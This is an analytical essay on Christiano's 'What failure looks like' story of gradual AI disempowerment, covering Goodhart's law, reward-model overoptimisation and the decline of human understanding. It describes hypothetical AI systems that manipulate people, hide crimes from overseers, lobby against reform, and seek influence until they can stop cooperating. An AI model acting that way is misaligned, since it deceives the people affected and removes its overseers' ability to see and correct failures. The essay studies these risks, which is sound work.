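# Measurable proxies and human understanding in the "going out with a whimper" story of AI failure

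## The 2019 post and the ideas it relies on

*What failure looks like* is a two-part essay about how artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, published it on 17 March 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. Part I, "You get what you measure", describes a slow failure in which AI systems get better and better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards anything else. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", which is why Part I is called the "whimper story".

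He thought real failure would probably not look like the familiar caricature of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over the rest of humanity. He did not claim that any of his concerns were new. In his scenario, AI is already at work across much of the economy before things go wrong, which means that progress cannot be too sudden. If AI went from modest to overwhelming ability very fast (a "fast takeoff"), he expected much the same problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, and he conceded that events would then look more like the caricature.

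The essay's account is also conditional, since it describes the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Christiano explained in AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, that a system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its users want. The definition concerns the system's aims, not its competence. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its employer likes them is still aligned.

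Readers can easily miss this condition. Wei Dai, one of the first commenters, read the post as a claim about AI risk in general and listed several disasters that it left out. Christiano replied that he was only trying to clarify what happens if intent alignment remains unsolved. He wanted a "business as usual" version of the story so that people could separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as war or a fast takeoff. He also wrote in the same thread that his median expectation was for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. In the post, he forecasts what failure would look like if intent alignment remains unsolved, but he doesn't estimate how likely failure is.

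Part II describes a sudden breakdown. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will perform well, because good performance is a way to gain influence, so training may well keep it. Such systems make themselves useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock means that people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Then they stop cooperating. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in the comments that Part II closely matches the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older story of an AI that prepares in secret before it takes over. Part I departs further from that story, since it doesn't require an AI system that wants power.

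Part I requires a measurable proxy and a great deal of trial and error. A measurable proxy is a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for something people care about, as reported crime stands in for actual crime. Trial-and-error optimization means trying or simulating many actions and keeping those that score best, without needing to know why they work. Christiano had machine learning in mind, which he described to one commenter as a few technologies that "try a bunch of things and do more of what works", or that consider many actions and take the one with the best predicted result. Both approaches need a score that can be computed quickly and with few resources, because they have to grade a huge number of attempts.

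That requirement favours some quantities over others. Manheim (2020) remarks in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that what is easy to measure is rarely the same as what is important. Nutrition researchers can cheaply ask people what they have eaten, but the answers are inaccurate and easy to falsify. Counting the lines of code a programmer writes is easier than judging how well the code performs.

### Goodhart's law

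The idea that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it long predates modern machine learning. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. The usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace it through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it in 1997. The social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the same problem independently, and Manheim thinks Campbell did so before Goodhart.

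The slogan covers several mechanisms, some of which involve people reacting to the measure. For example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for the number of questions, and students then ask questions that disrupt the lesson. A measure can also mislead when nobody reacts to it. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the few tallest people in a population are unlikely to be its few best players, so a coach who recruits on height alone will overrate the recruits.

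The slogan is also too strong as a general law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the defensible version using a measurable proxy M and a target V. Even if M and V are correlated in ordinary circumstances, the policy that maximizes M may not maximize V. This does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful, or that optimizing a proxy harder always makes the target worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and in the simplest case a little arithmetic is enough to work it out.

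### What selection does to a noisy measure

Suppose that someone has a number of strategies to choose from. Each has a true value V and a measurement error E. The two are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The chooser sees only the score, V + E, and takes the strategy with the highest one. On average this happens:

| Strategies tried | Score of the chosen strategy | True value of the chosen strategy | True value of the best strategy on offer |
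|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The last column is the expected maximum of 10, 1,000 or 1,000,000 standard normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴ for it, which yields about 1.54, 3.24 and 4.87. The score is the sum of two independent standard normal quantities, so its standard deviation is √2, and multiplying the maxima by √2 gives the scores in the table. The true value V is on average half of any given score, because V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way.

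The score overstates the true value by more as the search grows, by about 1.1 with ten strategies and about 3.4 with a million. But the true value also triples over that range. At every size of search, the chooser gets about 71% of what a perfect judge of V would have got. Trying more strategies always helps, but the gains slow down, and going from a thousand to a million adds only a little over 1 to the true value.

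*Photons = Tokens* (2026) uses essentially this model, calls the part of the gain that is only error "gaming waste", and concludes that stronger optimization does not help. This is true of the ratio of real to apparent gain, which stays fixed however many strategies one tries, but not of the real gain, which keeps growing under the paper's own formula.

The fraction is one half only when V and E have equal variances. If V's variance is twice E's, two thirds of the score is real. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the calculation to correlated values and errors. They also show that the correlation between score and true value among only the top scorers shrinks towards zero as the cutoff rises. In the example above, the correlation is 0.71 over all strategies, but by their formula it is only about 0.2 among those that score above 7. The score is then almost useless for ranking those strategies against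 each other, although they are excellent as a group. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

### When a few strategies score very high for no good reason

The reassuring result depends on the errors rarely being far from zero. Suppose instead that one strategy in 10,000 is also a trick, which inflates its score by up to 1,000 points and has no bearing on its true value. A search through ten strategies will include a trick about one time in a thousand, and a search through a thousand about one time in ten, so the first two rows of the table mostly hold. A search through a million will include about a hundred tricks, and the winner will almost certainly be one of those that inflate the score most. This search produces by far the highest score, close to 1,000, but the winner's true value is on average close to zero, about what the chooser would have got by picking a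 strategy at random.

The general version of this concerns heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme, not because both are fairly large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the strategies that reach it falls back to the average of all strategies. If the error is independent and thin-tailed, as a normal error is, and the true value has no ceiling, then the expected true value rises without limit.

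Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, for which they cite a 2017 paper whose first author was Christiano. Developers train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings and then train a language model to score well on it, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty does not guarantee much when the error is heavy-tailed, because a language model can then reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and be no more useful than the original.

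How hard one searches therefore matters as well as what one measures. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But for any amount of detail, a suitably limited agent can do better than the status quo with some proxy.

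In general, the chooser can't tell from the scores whether V or E has the heavier tail. If V is normal and E is heavy-tailed, swapping their distributions leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged. Two people could therefore see identical lists of scores, with the same extremely high score at the top, when that score is nearly all real benefit for one person and nearly all error for the other. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the known results in the same terms: optimization stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

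A list of scores without outliers is a better sign, since heavy-tailed error would normally produce outliers. Kwa and colleagues sampled tens of thousands of texts, scored them with two open reward models, and found distributions that looked mostly thin-tailed. This is reassuring only if the error is also independent of the true value, which they doubt. They construct a case in which the error is normal and averages zero at every level of true value, but occurs only among strategies of middling true value. The highest scores then come from those strategies, and the gain in true value again vanishes.

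*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in its most direct form for language models, "best-of-N" selection, in which a reward model scores N answers to a question and the top-scoring one is returned. True value has a ceiling here, since an answer cannot be better than correct. With independent normal errors in the scores, the expected quality of the chosen answer keeps rising towards the ceiling as N grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the ceiling. With heavy-tailed errors it eventually returns to the average, though this can take a very large N. In one simulation, quality was still rising at 512 candidates even though it provably had to fall later. When the error is most variable for the worst answers, even normal error can push expected quality below that of a random pick.

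Failures of this kind were rare in real data. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model that the team examined, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than the average answer. All six were in code generation. One involved a Starling reward model of the same size as the one that had looked thin-tailed to Kwa and colleagues, and picking programs by its score lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points.

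The team also tested which statistics would have predicted where limiting N helps. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing the right answers, did worse than guessing (0.355 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A statistic that compares the top-scoring answers with their actual correctness reached 0.983. A cruder check of how reliably the reward model ranks right answers above wrong ones did about as well, but both require knowing the right answers. Some methods use only the scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), for example, estimates the shape of the tail from the scores and adjusts how aggressively to select, but that shape does not determine how much of a high score reflects a better answer.

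Gui and colleagues could separate the good cases from the bad because they had a record of which answers were correct. Someone with only the score needs another way to tell whether a high-scoring strategy also does good.

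## What Part I says, step by step

Christiano begins Part I with a voter, Bob, and a candidate, Alice. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Or they can build a good model of how Bob behaves and use it to search for actions that would lead him to vote for her. Either way, the result comes soon and is easy to check.

But Christiano concludes that trial and error can't help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. No quick test separates a conversation that improved Bob's judgement from one that only made him feel sure. Christiano says whoever helps Bob has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well. They can still learn from data, but they need to know what it means. If Alice wins and wages fall the following year,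 for example, whether this counts against her depends on what would have happened under her opponent, which nobody can look up.

The rest of Part I applies this contrast to a whole society. Christiano wrote it as a story, but it can be set out as an argument in eleven steps. The notes in brackets show how much support he gives each step.

1. Trial and error works for goals that people can easily measure over short periods. (Argued, from Bob's vote.)
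2. It doesn't work for goals that people can't measure in this way. To reach those, people need to understand why an action should lead to a good result. (Argued, from Bob's decision.)
3. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so measurable goals become even easier to pursue compared with the rest. (Argued briefly.)
4. Human reasoning therefore loses ground to reasoning that trial and error has shaped, and measurable goals come to determine where society goes. (Asserted.)
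5. People try to direct the new power with measurable proxies, which eventually come apart from what people care about. (Illustrated with four examples.)
6. For a while, people notice these failures and repair the proxies. (Asserted.)
7. Eventually the repairs become too hard for human reasoning. This is the understanding step. (Asserted.)
8. People then leave the repairs to trial and error as well, so the repairs also serve a measurable goal. (The handover is asserted. The rest follows from the first step.)
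9. Large-scale attempts at correction fail, because existing systems work against them and states that hold back fall behind. (Asserted.)
10. There may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. (Argued, by describing what different groups would see.)
11. People lose any real ability to influence society's course. (Conclusion.)

### Why measurable goals pull ahead

Christiano gives five pairs of goals, and credits Wei Dai with making the first one clear:

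| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making them feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction they report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

He treats the five as one class, but people could discover some of these gaps much more easily than others. A city can survey its residents about crimes they never reported. Someone whose wealth exists only on paper may find out when they try to spend it. No comparable check exists for whether a person is living a good life, since someone content for bad reasons may give the same answers as someone content for good ones. So the objection that people would notice is stronger for crime than for a good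 life.

Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure, and machine learning widens the gap by letting people try a huge number of strategies. A campaign team might test ten leaflets by hand, while a language model can write and test a million messages. But this testing doesn't show whether each message left its reader better informed. Christiano adds that existing institutions already favour measurable goals, and that machine learning will amplify this tendency. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes this as differential progress, in which AI pushes measurable goals well past the point where they still correlate with what people want.

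"Trial and error" here refers to how people choose AI systems, not to how the systems themselves work. Christiano clarified this in 2021, when he replied to the AI researcher Richard Ngo in the comments on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. The systems may understand very well what they are doing. Crude systems that stumbled on good moves without understanding anything would probably be bad at running a company or a police force. But people don't understand the systems, so they can only choose among them by looking at results. They can reliably pick out systems that reach the goal only if the results are easy to check.

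He also said there that the argument does not depend on competition becoming fiercer, or on AI being bad for people overall. At present, human reasoning is almost the only thing that deliberately steers the future. People could gain enormously from AI and still end up with a much smaller share of influence over the future.

### Four proxies that come apart

People will not simply hand the future over to whatever is easy to measure. They will choose measurable proxies for what they care about and have AI systems pursue those. Christiano describes four cases:

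| Proxy | What it looks like early | What it looks like late |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit | Companies make money by giving consumers something of value | Companies make money mostly by manipulating consumers, bringing regulators under their influence, extortion and theft |
| Investors' sense of impact | Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies and spend some of the money on changing the world | Advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have changed it |
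| Complaints to the police and people's reported sense of security | Complaints fall and people say they feel safer | Police hide their failures, suppress complaints, create a false sense of security, and coerce and manipulate citizens |
| Laws that seem to help | Legislation appears to deal with real problems and help constituents | Legislation weakens people's ability to see problems and feeds them convincing stories about where the world is going |

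The late column follows the post closely. Christiano says much less about the early stage, and in all four cases he connects it to the late stage with the word "eventually". He doesn't say how long the change takes or what the stages in between look like.

In each case, the measure can keep improving throughout. A graph of profits or complaints to the police may not show when companies stopped earning money by serving customers, or when the police stopped preventing crime and started discouraging people from reporting it.

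Three of the four measures also depend on what people believe. Investors have to feel that their money did some good, residents have to feel safe, and voters have to think that a law helps. Better conditions can improve such a measure, but so can changed beliefs, and changing beliefs may be the easier option once the easiest improvements in conditions have been made. This matters later in the argument, because people need accurate beliefs to see that a proxy has failed. It also weakens the check on paper wealth, because investors do get to spend their money but rely on their advisers to find out what it achieved.

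Corporate profit fits the pattern least well on its own. People usually know when someone robs them or extorts money from them, and they can go to the police or demand a new law. Companies could make most of their money from extortion only if law enforcement and legislation had already gone wrong. The four failures therefore support each other, and each is less plausible in an otherwise healthy society.

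### Repairing the proxies

Christiano expects people to cope with these problems for a while by recognizing when a proxy has gone wrong, improving it, and adding specific restrictions against manipulation or abuse. Donald Hobson, commenting on the 2019 post, gave the example of a system meant to reduce crime that makes the forms for reporting crime longer. Fewer people report crimes, but officials quickly see why and stop it. Hobson thought people would have to patch such a system many times before it found a method they wouldn't notice, and he expected the delays and public mistrust to slow its adoption. However, his example also shows a limit of patching, since people remove only the tricks they can see and the search continues among the rest.

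Christiano writes that as the whole system becomes more complex, repairing it becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly" and needs its own trial and error. The repair process then also pursues some easily measured goal, perhaps over a longer period.

In a made-up example, a financial regulator has to stop lenders from misleading their customers. At first its staff read the complaints, find that sales messages hide a fee, and ban hidden fees. They know why the ban should help. Some years later, each lender's AI system writes a different message for every customer and changes its approach every week. The staff can still read complaints, but they can no longer tell what about the messages misleads people, or predict what a new rule would do. So the regulator uses an AI system that tries different rules in different regions and keeps the ones that lead to the fewest complaints.

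Suppose that lenders in one region mislead 1,000 customers a month, and that 400 of them complain. The system tests two rules:

| | Customers misled | Share who complain | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Limits on sales messages | 750 | 40% | 300 |
| A longer complaint form | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

The system keeps the longer form, though it has helped nobody. The staff might well catch this, as Hobson's officials did, and forbid any rule that makes complaining harder. But the system keeps searching, and may next choose a technical rule about the wording of contracts that happens to steer lenders towards messages that leave customers misled but content. The staff don't fully understand the rule, and they see complaints fall, just as they would if it worked. No one at the regulator or the lenders has to intend this result.

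The finance ministry may suspect that complaints are a poor guide and decide to judge the regulator every five years by asking borrowers whether lenders treated them fairly. This is an improvement, because people who gave up on the long form can now report what happened. It still misses customers who never learned that a lender had misled them. If the ministry understood the market well enough, it could look for those customers. In the story it lacks that understanding, so it tries several ways of setting up the regulator and keeps the one with the best survey results, which makes the survey the new target, one level above the complaints.

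Trial and error always needs a score, which explains the move from complaints to a survey. The outcome can still be good. Each new measure may fix the worst faults of the last one, and, as with the search among noisy scores, people can benefit from an imperfect measure if its errors aren't extreme. The outcome is bad only if the top-level measure still misses something important and the search is strong enough to exploit the gap.

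Christiano argued in 2021 that people, companies and governments pursue a mixture of goals, and that those with easily measured goals are more successful and so come to control a growing share of resources. On this view, even if the ministry's leaders used good judgement, it could still lose influence to organizations that pursue only measurable goals.

Christiano then says that large-scale attempts to fix the problem will eventually run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". For example, a ban on personalized sales messages would cost lenders money, so each lender's AI system would look for ways to prevent it, such as lobbying legislators or warning borrowers that they will lose access to credit. The systems would not need to coordinate, since the ban would hurt all of them. In his AXRP interview, Christiano described a later stage, when people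 have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves. By then they have no alternative, and the system could stop them from undoing the change. Almost all of the "people" who do anything in the world, by which he seems to mean AI systems, would not want it undone.

### What people would see, and how the story ends

In Part I of Christiano's story, much of the public already has a vague picture of where the world is heading and a vague sense that something is wrong. There may be strong populist movements for reform, but they are mostly badly aimed because their supporters don't know which changes would help.

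Intellectual elites are unsure whether things are going well. People get richer for a while, and in the short term the loss of control looks like familiar problems, such as corporate lobbying or employees who serve their own interests rather than their employer's. People can also reasonably ask whether the long-term purposes that AI systems serve are much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In a summary on *Sam Clarke's Shortform*, Clarke writes more explicitly that the world at first looks great and most people are much richer than today.

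Some states try to stop, but Christiano expects them to fall behind quickly, both economically and militarily. He adds that appearing prosperous is one of the measurable goals the system pursues, so a government that compares its cautious economy with its neighbours' may overestimate what it is giving up. But the neighbours' prosperity can't be only an appearance, because if cautious states fall behind militarily, AI systems elsewhere must be producing real weapons and wealth. Part I therefore describes a world in which AI is very productive by many ordinary standards, but less and less of what it produces serves what people want.

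These reactions explain why Christiano thinks there may be no single point when people agree that the world has gone off the rails. Each change resembles something people have tolerated before, and those who object disagree about what is wrong. AI systems are already working to improve some of the measures that might settle the matter, such as those of prosperity and security.

In the end, human reasoning can't compete with manipulation and deception that keep improving through trial and error. People still hold the levers of power, but these have less and less effect, until people have no real influence over where society goes. By the time humanity spreads to other stars, today's values are one force among many, and not an especially strong one. Part I doesn't mention mass death or general poverty, and people have disagreed about how bad such an ending would be.

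The line about the stars gives a misleading sense of the pace. In the comments, Christiano called it the "worst offender" in the post. He expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", a period of explosive technological growth, so an onlooker might see the whimper as brief. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He focused on those years because they were the last in which people could have changed the outcome. In 2021 he called it "an error" to have left out what comes after the singularity, since readers who expect less acceleration in growth will understand the story very differently. He also thought the whimper might become abrupt if people resisted.

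### The steps with the least support

Four claims carry most of the weight in Part I and have little argument behind them in the text:

- **Repair becomes too hard for human reasoning.** If this is false, people keep fixing the proxies and the story stops there. The only reason in the post is that the system becomes more complex. But AI might also help people to reason better, as Rohin Shah pointed out in the comments, and the post doesn't explain why this help would fall short. Christiano gave another reason in 2021: change may accelerate so much that people have very little time to replace bad systems with better ones.
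- **AI systems pursue measurable goals over long periods.** Bob's vote gives an answer within weeks, but running a police force or an economy takes years, and developers can't wait decades for each training signal. Their systems have to learn from shorter tasks and carry something over to longer ones. Christiano needs that something to be the pursuit of good measurements, when it could instead be an understanding of what people want. He admitted to Ngo that he had "glossed over" this in the post, and called it the key point.
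- **The systems' efforts add up to resistance.** Millions of systems with different goals will often work against each other. A lender may welcome a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself. Christiano doesn't say in the post why these efforts would block reform instead of largely cancelling out. His argument in AXRP is more convincing, but it applies once AI systems already do most of the world's work, and so it can't explain why people failed to change course earlier.
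- **States can't hold back without falling behind.** Christiano gives this half a sentence. How far a cautious state falls behind depends on how much its restrictions cost, and a ban on AI would cost far more than a rule against manipulative sales messages. He also doesn't discuss whether states could agree to hold back together.

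## Three kinds of human understanding in the story

Part I turns on the claim that repairing the proxies eventually becomes too hard for human reasoning. But "human reasoning" covers several abilities, and a society could lose one of them and keep the others. Three matter to the story:

| | The question it answers | Wording in Part I |
|---|---|---|
| Causal understanding | Why should this action lead to a good result? | "what we are doing and why it will yield good outcomes" |
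| Outcome judgement | Are the results in fact good? | "our ability to actually perceive problems" |
| System understanding | How does the whole arrangement work, and how could people repair its proxies? | "as the system becomes more complex, that job itself becomes too challenging" |

This division is an interpretation, not one Christiano makes himself. He uses the verb "understand" only twice in Part I, both times in the passage about Bob's vote. Later he writes about "human reasoning", about "recognizing" problems, and about an "incomprehensible system". He may have had a single declining ability in mind. The three are separated here because different things weaken them, and an objection can succeed against one without applying to the others. Someone who argues that people would notice rising crime, for example, has defended outcome judgement but hasn't shown that anyone could fix the police.

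### Causal understanding

Causal understanding lets people make good choices before the results are in. A ministry planning a school reform can't wait twenty years to see how the pupils turn out, so it has to rely on some account of how children learn. People also need it to interpret results. More complaints to the police may mean policing has got worse, or that residents now trust the police enough to complain.

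In Part I, competition erodes the influence of human understanding, as human reasoning becomes weaker "compared to new forms of reasoning honed by trial-and-error". A criminologist in that world may know more than any criminologist today. But if a police department gets better figures from an AI system that nobody can explain, it will probably use the system, and its decisions will no longer depend on her knowledge.

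If people lost only this, the damage would often be modest. Doctors have prescribed many drugs without knowing how they worked, because trials showed that patients got better. People who can still recognize good results can learn from them in the same way, but they learn later. That delay is a serious problem when a decision's results take decades to appear or when nobody can undo the decision.

### Outcome judgement

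People need outcome judgement to see that a proxy has failed, so the early repairs in Part I all depend on it. It is also useful to people with no expertise. A voter who knows nothing about police work can still see that her street has become dangerous and vote against the mayor.

Part I assumes from the start that people cannot quickly judge the things they care about most, since otherwise they could pursue those things directly by trial and error. They may still be able to judge them slowly, as when residents look back over ten years and agree that the city has declined. The later steps of the story require this slower judgement to fail too, or to come too late to be useful.

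Manipulation and hidden information weaken outcome judgement, as in Christiano's police example. In the comments, he gave another reason it could fail, even if nobody hides anything. To see that something was deeply wrong, people would have to engage with "complicated facts about the situation that are beyond human comprehension". Outcome judgement then fails because system understanding has already failed. This is more plausible for some outcomes than for others. A family knows when a burglar has been in the house, but may be unable to tell whether a complicated pension product leaves it with any real control over its savings.

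If people lost outcome judgement but kept the other two kinds of understanding, they would know why their policies ought to work but wouldn't find out when they were wrong. They would go on using old theories after conditions had changed. However, they would know enough about the system to see where false reports could enter it, and could set up an independent check. So this loss would be hard to sustain on its own.

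### System understanding

A person can know why one rule works without being able to predict how it will interact with a thousand others. System understanding lets people repair one proxy without breaking another, and it becomes harder to maintain as complexity grows. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk on AI risk, says that people have a better chance of understanding an AI system if there are fewer such systems and more human labour goes into deploying each one. Part I describes the opposite conditions, since AI systems spread through the whole economy and take over work that people used to do. Christiano adds that some risk would remain even if almost any single factor in the talk were removed, so his case doesn't depend on complexity alone.

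It isn't obvious whether a society run by AI systems would be harder to understand than one run by people. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) argues that it may be, because machine learning systems are hard to interpret. Most human institutions are at least partly open to inspection, he says, so people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments because he thought machine learning systems were far more interpretable than people, so replacing people one by one shouldn't make much difference. But he thought a single system that replaced a whole institution probably would be harder to understand.

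Another commenter, Ofer, doubted even the first half of this. One can ask a newspaper editor, or other editors, why an article was put on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed a particular post to a particular user. Shah replied that AI systems would very likely communicate in natural language, and he expected them to do separate jobs much as people do, though he called part of this case "not a particularly strong argument". Clarke pointed out that the best division of labour for AI systems might look nothing like a human organization, where people start at the bottom and earn trust as they learn. If so, the threat to system understanding depends heavily on how organizations divide the work, as well as on how much of it they automate.

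Societies already manage with little system understanding. No one knows a national economy well enough to predict every effect of a new tax, but governments change course when unemployment rises, and voters replace governments that don't. These corrections are clumsy, but they can work because people see the results.

The same is true when people make repairs by trial and error. If the regulator that tested rules on lenders could have counted misled customers instead of complaints, the same search would have helped customers, even though nobody there understood the winning rule. So losing system understanding does much more harm when people have also lost outcome judgement.

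### How they come apart in one city

In a hypothetical city, an AI system directs patrols, processes crime reports and writes to residents. The council scores the system on how few complaints residents make and how safe they say they feel.

In one version, residents have outcome judgement without causal understanding. They know that crime is rising because burglars have broken into their homes and their neighbours' homes, but they don't know whether the cause is a change in patrols, a new gang or something else. They can vote the mayor out, but the next mayor will have no better idea what to do.

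In another version, the councillors know how the system works but get false reports. Last year the city had 10,000 burglaries, and victims reported half of them. This year it had 12,000, but the system made the report form longer, and victims reported only 35%. The council sees reported burglaries fall by 16%, from 5,000 to 4,200, although actual burglaries rose by 20%. The councillors know the system could produce a false improvement, but they can't tell from the figures whether it has. A household survey would show whether burglaries had really fallen, provided the system couldn't influence the answers.

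Now suppose the councillors have done the survey. They know that burglaries have risen, that the longer form hid the rise, and that the system moved patrols away from the suburbs where most of the burglaries took place. They still need a better measure. If they score the system on the survey, it can send people reassuring letters the week before. If they score it on insurance claims, its score improves whenever people give up their insurance. They could combine several measures, but they can't predict which flaw in the new measure the system will exploit next. The councillors have causal understanding and outcome judgement but lack system understanding. They can still switch the system off and go back to human dispatchers, but they would lose whatever it did well.

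Clarke discusses the real case of CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' promotion and pay. He says it made cities much safer at first but later led to widespread misreporting. In New York one year, according to Clarke, recorded crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. If both figures are right, the share of crimes that were recorded had dropped to a third of its earlier level. Anyone who relied on the statistics was right that crime had fallen but badly wrong about how much. The officers could correct the figure because they had seen both the crimes and the paperwork. A city that automated the recording of crime might have nobody who had seen both.

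Christiano's police example also includes coercion, which doesn't fit any of the three losses. A resident who keeps quiet because she fears the police may understand the situation perfectly but can't safely act on what she knows.

### What many people suspect and what everyone accepts

In Part I, Christiano expects many people to feel uneasy without agreeing on what is wrong, so the story does not require everyone to be fooled. This sets it apart from some later stories. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that in one such scenario AI systems run society without any challenge from people.

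Individual judgement can differ from shared recognition even when everyone is honest and paying attention. Suppose crime in a city has risen by 5%. Each resident estimates the change from what they happen to see, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. About 60% of residents will think that crime has risen. Any one resident could easily be wrong, but the average of 10,000 estimates would almost certainly be within one point of the truth.

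Now suppose that misleading official reports lower everyone's estimate by 8 points. About 44% of residents still correctly think that crime has risen. The reports changed the minds of about one resident in six, which was enough to turn a majority into a minority. The average estimate is now a fall of 3%, and asking more people won't correct it, because averaging only removes mistakes that people make independently. In Part I, people's mistakes increasingly have a common source, because more and more of what they hear comes from systems that gain when they are satisfied.

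Public argument may widen the gap. Clarke observes that people who think the world is fine will be able to cite clear figures, since AI systems are improving exactly those figures, while people who disagree may have only a feeling that life could be better. A careful person who knows her impressions are unreliable might reasonably trust the figures.

People can also agree that things are bad but disagree about why. Residents could all accept that crime had risen, while some blamed the patrols, others the courts and others newcomers. Christiano's badly aimed reform movements seem to be in this position. Their members have some outcome judgement but little of the other two kinds of understanding, so their pressure doesn't lead to useful repairs.

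### Cause or effect

In Part I, Christiano first presents lost understanding as an effect, listing people's weakened ability to see problems among the ways that proxies diverge from what they are meant to measure. In the next paragraph it is a cause that makes repairs too hard, because people can't fix failures that they can't see or understand.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar loop. Institutions begin to bypass people because human deliberation looks expensive beside a fast algorithm, not because people are ignorant. The people bypassed then lose the ability to exercise judgement, which makes it harder for them to contest the next decision. The paper says they lose social standing as well as expertise, and experts can't contest much if nobody has to listen to them.

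A loop like this can run out of control, but it can also settle down. Suppose that each year a police AI system finds ten new ways of making a city look safer than it is. Inspectors review all the methods in use, old and new, and at first they catch and ban 80% of them. But each method they miss hides some evidence and lowers the next year's catch rate. The table shows how many hidden methods remain at the end of each year:

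| Effect of each hidden method on the catch rate | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 percentage point | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowers it by 5 percentage points | 2.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 19.2 | 29.2 |

In the first row, the inspectors never eliminate the hidden methods, but the number stays near three. In the second row, they are catching nothing by the eighth year. The two cities are identical at the end of the first year, so nobody could tell them apart at that point from the inspectors' record.

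The difference is how far one deception protects the others. A longer report form hides burglaries, but it doesn't stop an inspector from finding a false patrol log. A campaign that convinces the council that inspectors are a waste of money protects every deception at once. The story in Part I depends on a good deal of the second sort happening early, while people still understand fairly well what is going on and would have reason to object. Christiano doesn't argue for this in the post. His examples make it plausible that optimizing a proxy will damage people's understanding, but not that the damage will compound faster than people can repair it.

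### Whether the story survives if people keep each kind

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over civilization and will never have a realistic way to get it back. It notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so dependence alone does not count as disempowerment. By this standard, a loss of understanding matters to Christiano's conclusion if it takes away people's influence or their means of recovering it.

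Even if people keep all the causal understanding they have today, the story barely changes, because human reasoning only has to decline relative to its competitors. To prevent the failure, causal understanding would have to grow quickly enough for people to choose AI systems and policies based on an understanding of why they should work. AI might help by improving human reasoning, as Rohin Shah suggested, but people would still have to distinguish an AI system's true explanations from its merely convincing ones.

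If people keep system understanding, they can go on repairing the proxies, and the failure in the story doesn't happen. But people don't understand today's economy or government especially well, and both become much more complicated in Part I. People would therefore have to gain a great deal of system understanding just to stay able to make repairs.

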